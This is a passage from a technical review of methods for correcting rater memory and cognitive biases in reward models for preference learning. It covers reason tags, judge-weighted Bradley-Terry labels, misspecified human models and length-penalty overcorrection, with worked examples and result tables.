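- Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ask people to tag the reasons for their choices, such as safety or a shorter path. They note that choices between clips don't uniquely determine the reward for each step. Their formula gives each step 90% of the weight of the one before it, the opposite of a recency effect.

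Reason tags could be useful when raters compare conversations, since "solved my problem" is a better reason to prefer one than "ended pleasantly". But raters who have forgotten the middle of a conversation may not realize that they gave it too little weight.

### Discounting doubtful choices

Horter and colleagues reduce the influence of individual labels instead of modelling how raters combine moments. For each choice, an AI judge estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The label then gets this weight, which replaces the fixed β in the Bradley-Terry formula:

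β = logistic(k(θ − D)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The weight is one half when D equals the threshold θ, and k controls how steeply it falls there. On their larger data set, the researchers set k to 30 and θ to 0.40. A choice with D at 0.2 keeps nearly its full weight (0.998), while one with D at 0.5 gets only 0.05, so the method almost discards labels with D well above θ.

Unlike a fixed β, a varying weight can change which answer wins. Suppose three labels favour a biased answer and one favours a sound answer. If D is 0.45 for the biased answer and 0.35 for the sound one, the three biased labels have a combined weight of 0.55 and the sound label has a weight of 0.82, so the sound answer wins.

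Horter and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions:

- BRU has 205 questions on eight biases: anchoring, base-rate neglect, the conjunction fallacy, the gambler's fallacy, insensitivity to sample size, overconfidence, the regression fallacy and the sunk-cost fallacy.
- CogBias has 30,000 cases on 30 biases. The researchers left out stereotyping, which they consider a social bias.

They paired a sound answer with a biased one for each question and made the labels themselves. By default, three labels favoured the biased answer for every one that favoured the sound answer. None of the eight biases in BRU is a memory bias. Neither set tests how the peak-end rule affects raters, because nobody went through an experience and then judged it from memory.

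The table shows how often the model chose the sound answer on CogBias after training with different mixtures of labels. Before training, it chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels per sound label | Fixed weight (β = 1) | Weight set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Even when most labels were biased, adjusting the weights raised the share of sound answers on BRU from about 10% to 49.2%. But models chose between only two answers, so 49.2% is no better than guessing, and the test had just 21 questions.

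The method depends on the judge recognising the bias. On CogBias, the share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four biases on which the judge's accuracy was close to chance. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples per bias to find cases where the judge was consistently wrong and reverse its estimates.

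Memory bias would be harder to detect than these fallacies. The judge can tell from the text that the chosen conversation ends well, but not whether the rater had forgotten the middle. If the judge treats every choice of a strong ending as suspicious, it will discard sound choices too. Suppose 90 of 100 raters, with full transcripts open, prefer a conversation because its last turn repairs their program. If the judge gives each of their choices a D of 0.5, those 90 choices have a combined weight of about 4, while the other ten keep a combined weight of nearly 10. The reward model would learn to prefer the conversation without the repair.

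Developers could test a judge by having people choose once from memory and again with the transcripts open. A useful judge would give higher values of D to the choices that people change the second time.

### When the assumed bias is wrong

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases in small decision problems, then tried to infer what those people wanted from their actions. One simulated person had a bias based on duration neglect and pursued the single best moment instead of the largest total. The researchers found that treating biased people as merely careless could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour altogether. A model that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed carelessness.

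This is encouraging for a developer who knows that memory favours endings but not by how much. However, the simulated people chose actions and did not rate past experiences.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in a model of human behaviour affect the rewards estimated with it. They prove that even a small error can make the estimate badly wrong if it affects exactly the actions in the data, though they consider this case contrived. Under milder conditions, the expected squared error in the rewards is at most proportional to the average error in the model of human behaviour. One of these conditions, log-concavity, limits how the probabilities of different actions change with the rewards. A peak term can violate it, because improving a turn suddenly matters more once that turn becomes the best one.

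The corrections need different information and fail in different ways:

| Correction | What it needs | Likely failure if raters lack the assumed bias |
|---|---|---|
| Weights estimated from turn ratings | Momentary ratings and verdicts from memory for the same conversations | It marks down conversations that deserved credit for their endings |
| Bias term for a declared attribute | A detectable attribute and a trusted way to set the shared bias | It treats a quality that people value as a bias |
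| Weights learned from choices | Many comparisons and a way to keep the bias out of the rewards | Discarding the weights loses moments that mattered |
| Less weight for doubtful choices | A judge that recognises the bias | It discards sound choices and can reverse a preference |

The error can be large enough to reverse the preference. Suppose a rater with everything in view prefers B by 0.5 because only B solved the problem. A developer who assumes that memory has shifted the gap by 1.17 points toward B would record that the rater prefers A by 0.67.

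Ferrara and colleagues tested an older method with a built-in length penalty and found that it overcorrected in practice. It removed 77–89% of the length that ordinary DPO had added, but the model then favoured the shorter answer when two answers differed in length. With a stronger penalty, answers became very short and used more formatting than under ordinary DPO. A correction for endings could similarly push an assistant towards creating striking moments in the middle of a conversation.

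A developer can catch such errors by holding out some full-view choices from fitting. If the correction works, the corrected reward model should predict those choices better than an uncorrected one, even if it predicts choices made from memory less well.
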